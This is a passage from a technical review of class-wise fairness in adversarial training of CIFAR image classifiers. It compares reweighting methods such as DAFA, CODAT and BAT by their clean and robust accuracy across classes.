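| Wide ResNet, follow-up | No | 95.4% | 86.3% | 9.1 |
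| Wide ResNet, follow-up | Yes | 92.9% | 80.7% | 12.2 |

Balancing lowered average accuracy in both kinds of training, but more in adversarial training. The accuracy lost to adversarial training therefore grew in all three comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.1 points, even though the class gap had mostly closed. In the follow-up, the worst class of the adversarially trained ResNet56 went from 27.9 points below average to 6.0.

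Average robust accuracy also fell, by 8.6 points on both ResNet56 networks and by 9.5 points on the wide ResNet, although the worst class became more robust in all three networks.

Part of this loss probably comes from the method. It changes a class's weight by the same step whether the class is 1 point or 20 points from the average, and it keeps adjusting however small the gap is. FRL, which stops adjusting once the gap is small enough, lost only half a point on CIFAR-10. Benz and colleagues also found that larger steps narrowed the gap between classes further but lowered average accuracy more. Their results are therefore good evidence that balancing does not recover the lost accuracy, but the drop in average accuracy is larger than balancing requires.

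Another of their experiments shows that weighting one class heavily can be inefficient, even in standard training. Giving cats ten times the usual weight raised accuracy on cats only from 83.7% to 84.1%, and lowered average accuracy from 92.9% to 90.8%. Giving them 100 times the usual weight raised accuracy on cats to 97.0% but lowered the average to 60.9%.

### Methods that target robustness

Newer methods mostly try to even out robust accuracy between classes. Shah and colleagues list work on this problem up to 2026. CFA (class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training) gives each class its own radius and its own penalty for unstable predictions, and adjusts both during training.

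*DAFA* moves weight between classes that the network confuses. For cats and dogs, it averages the probability that the network gives to "dog" over attacked images of cats, and does the same over attacked images of dogs. If these averages are 0.2 and 0.4, their product, 0.08, is the weight that moves from dogs to cats at the standard setting. Dissimilar classes such as cats and ships exchange almost no weight. The resulting weights scale both the loss on clean images and the radius.

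WAT (worst-class adversarial training) minimizes the robust loss of whichever class currently has the highest. Zhi and colleagues propose a gentler version, CODAT, which lets the class weights differ from equal weights only by a limited amount η. Because the worst permitted weights have an exact formula, the whole method reduces to minimizing

$$\text{average class loss}+\sqrt{\eta\cdot\text{variance of the class losses}}$$

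With η = 0.25, a class whose loss is one standard deviation above the average gets 1.5 times the normal weight, and a class one standard deviation below gets half the normal weight.

Lee and colleagues trained most of these methods with the same network and schedule on CIFAR-10. They measured robust accuracy with a strong adaptive attack and averaged the results over three runs.

| Method | Average clean accuracy | Worst-class clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
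|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | 82.04% | 65.70% | 49.80% | 21.31% |
| FRL | 80.72% | 71.33% | 47.62% | 26.47% |
| CFA | 76.79% | 59.98% | 48.32% | 27.04% |
| WAT | 80.38% | 68.88% | 46.95% | 28.84% |
| *DAFA* | 81.63% | 67.90% | 49.05% | 30.53% |

Every method made the worst class more robust, and none raised average clean accuracy. CFA even lowered clean accuracy on the worst class. Its average clean accuracy rose to 79.81% with its original settings, but TRADES reached 84.08% with the same schedule.

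In a separate comparison with PGD training, CODAT also closed much of the gap in robustness between classes without restoring average clean accuracy. Worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 18.80% to 32.30%, while average accuracy under attack barely changed (47.01% to 46.57%). Average clean accuracy fell from 83.81% to 80.62%, and clean accuracy on the worst class rose by only one point.

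On CIFAR-100, CODAT lowered average clean accuracy from 57.52% to 55.90% and left the worst class at 20%. Each class has so few test images that differences of a few points in the worst class mean little, so *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), which uses softened labels from another network, reports the worst tenth of the classes instead. It also reports the standard deviation between classes divided by their average accuracy. That ratio can fall because the classes are more equal or because the average is higher, so the average needs to be reported with it.

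### An apparent exception

One method did raise average clean accuracy. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces BAT, which changes the attack used in training. The attack stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, and the network trains on the last version it got right and the first it got wrong. Images that are easy to attack therefore get smaller perturbations. BAT also adds a loss term that pushes the predictions for both versions toward equal probabilities for all classes, so that attacks do not keep turning images into the same few classes.

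In the equal-training comparison by Lee and colleagues, BAT raised clean accuracy from 82.04% to 86.68% on average and from 65.70% to 72.04% on the worst class, but it lowered robust accuracy from 49.80% to 45.94% on average and from 21.31% to 17.59% on the worst class. Taken alone, the clean gains look like the recovery we would expect from a shared cause.

When its robustness term has less weight, ordinary TRADES gives much the same result as BAT. With β at 1 instead of 6, and without any balancing, it had 87.78% average clean accuracy, 74.70% on the worst class and 43.70% average robust accuracy. We would therefore expect BAT's higher clean accuracy given its weaker robustness.

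Sun and colleagues found BAT both more accurate and more robust than PGD training, with the average robust error under a 20-step PGD attack falling from 52.90% to 44.48%. Under AutoAttack, however, Zhi and colleagues found BAT less robust, with a robust accuracy of 44.90% against 47.01% for PGD training.

### Same average, smaller gap

Lee and colleagues ran the cleanest test, using a partial version of *DAFA* that added only its class weights to PGD training and kept the same radius for every class. Clean accuracy on the worst class rose from 64.55% to 69.11%. The averages hardly changed, going from 84.66% to 84.68% for clean accuracy and from 48.65% to 48.53% for robust accuracy. If the same class was worst both times, it gained 4.6 points while the other nine lost about 4.4 points combined.

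Similar tests with TRADES on a PreAct-ResNet18 and a wide ResNet changed average clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points and raised accuracy on the worst class by 2.6 and 1.1 points, respectively. Since the gap between classes can shrink with average accuracy barely changing, how training balances the classes can't be the main cause of the overall loss of accuracy.

The weak classes still matter to the total. Sun and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 without birds, cats, deer and dogs, and its average clean error was 5.15%, compared with 13.43% for all ten classes. When they left out cars, frogs, ships and trucks instead, the worst class's error stayed about the same, at 32.64% compared with 31.47%. A task with fewer classes is easier anyway, and there was no standard network for comparison, so these figures do not measure the accuracy lost to adversarial training. But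 they suggest that the easy classes were not what made the worst class so hard.

Reweighting changes which of two similar animals the network favours when it cannot tell them apart, but it does not supply the robust features or extra photographs that might let the network distinguish them. Most of the errors that adversarial training adds can therefore occur in a few similar classes, even though reweighting those classes does not remove the errors.
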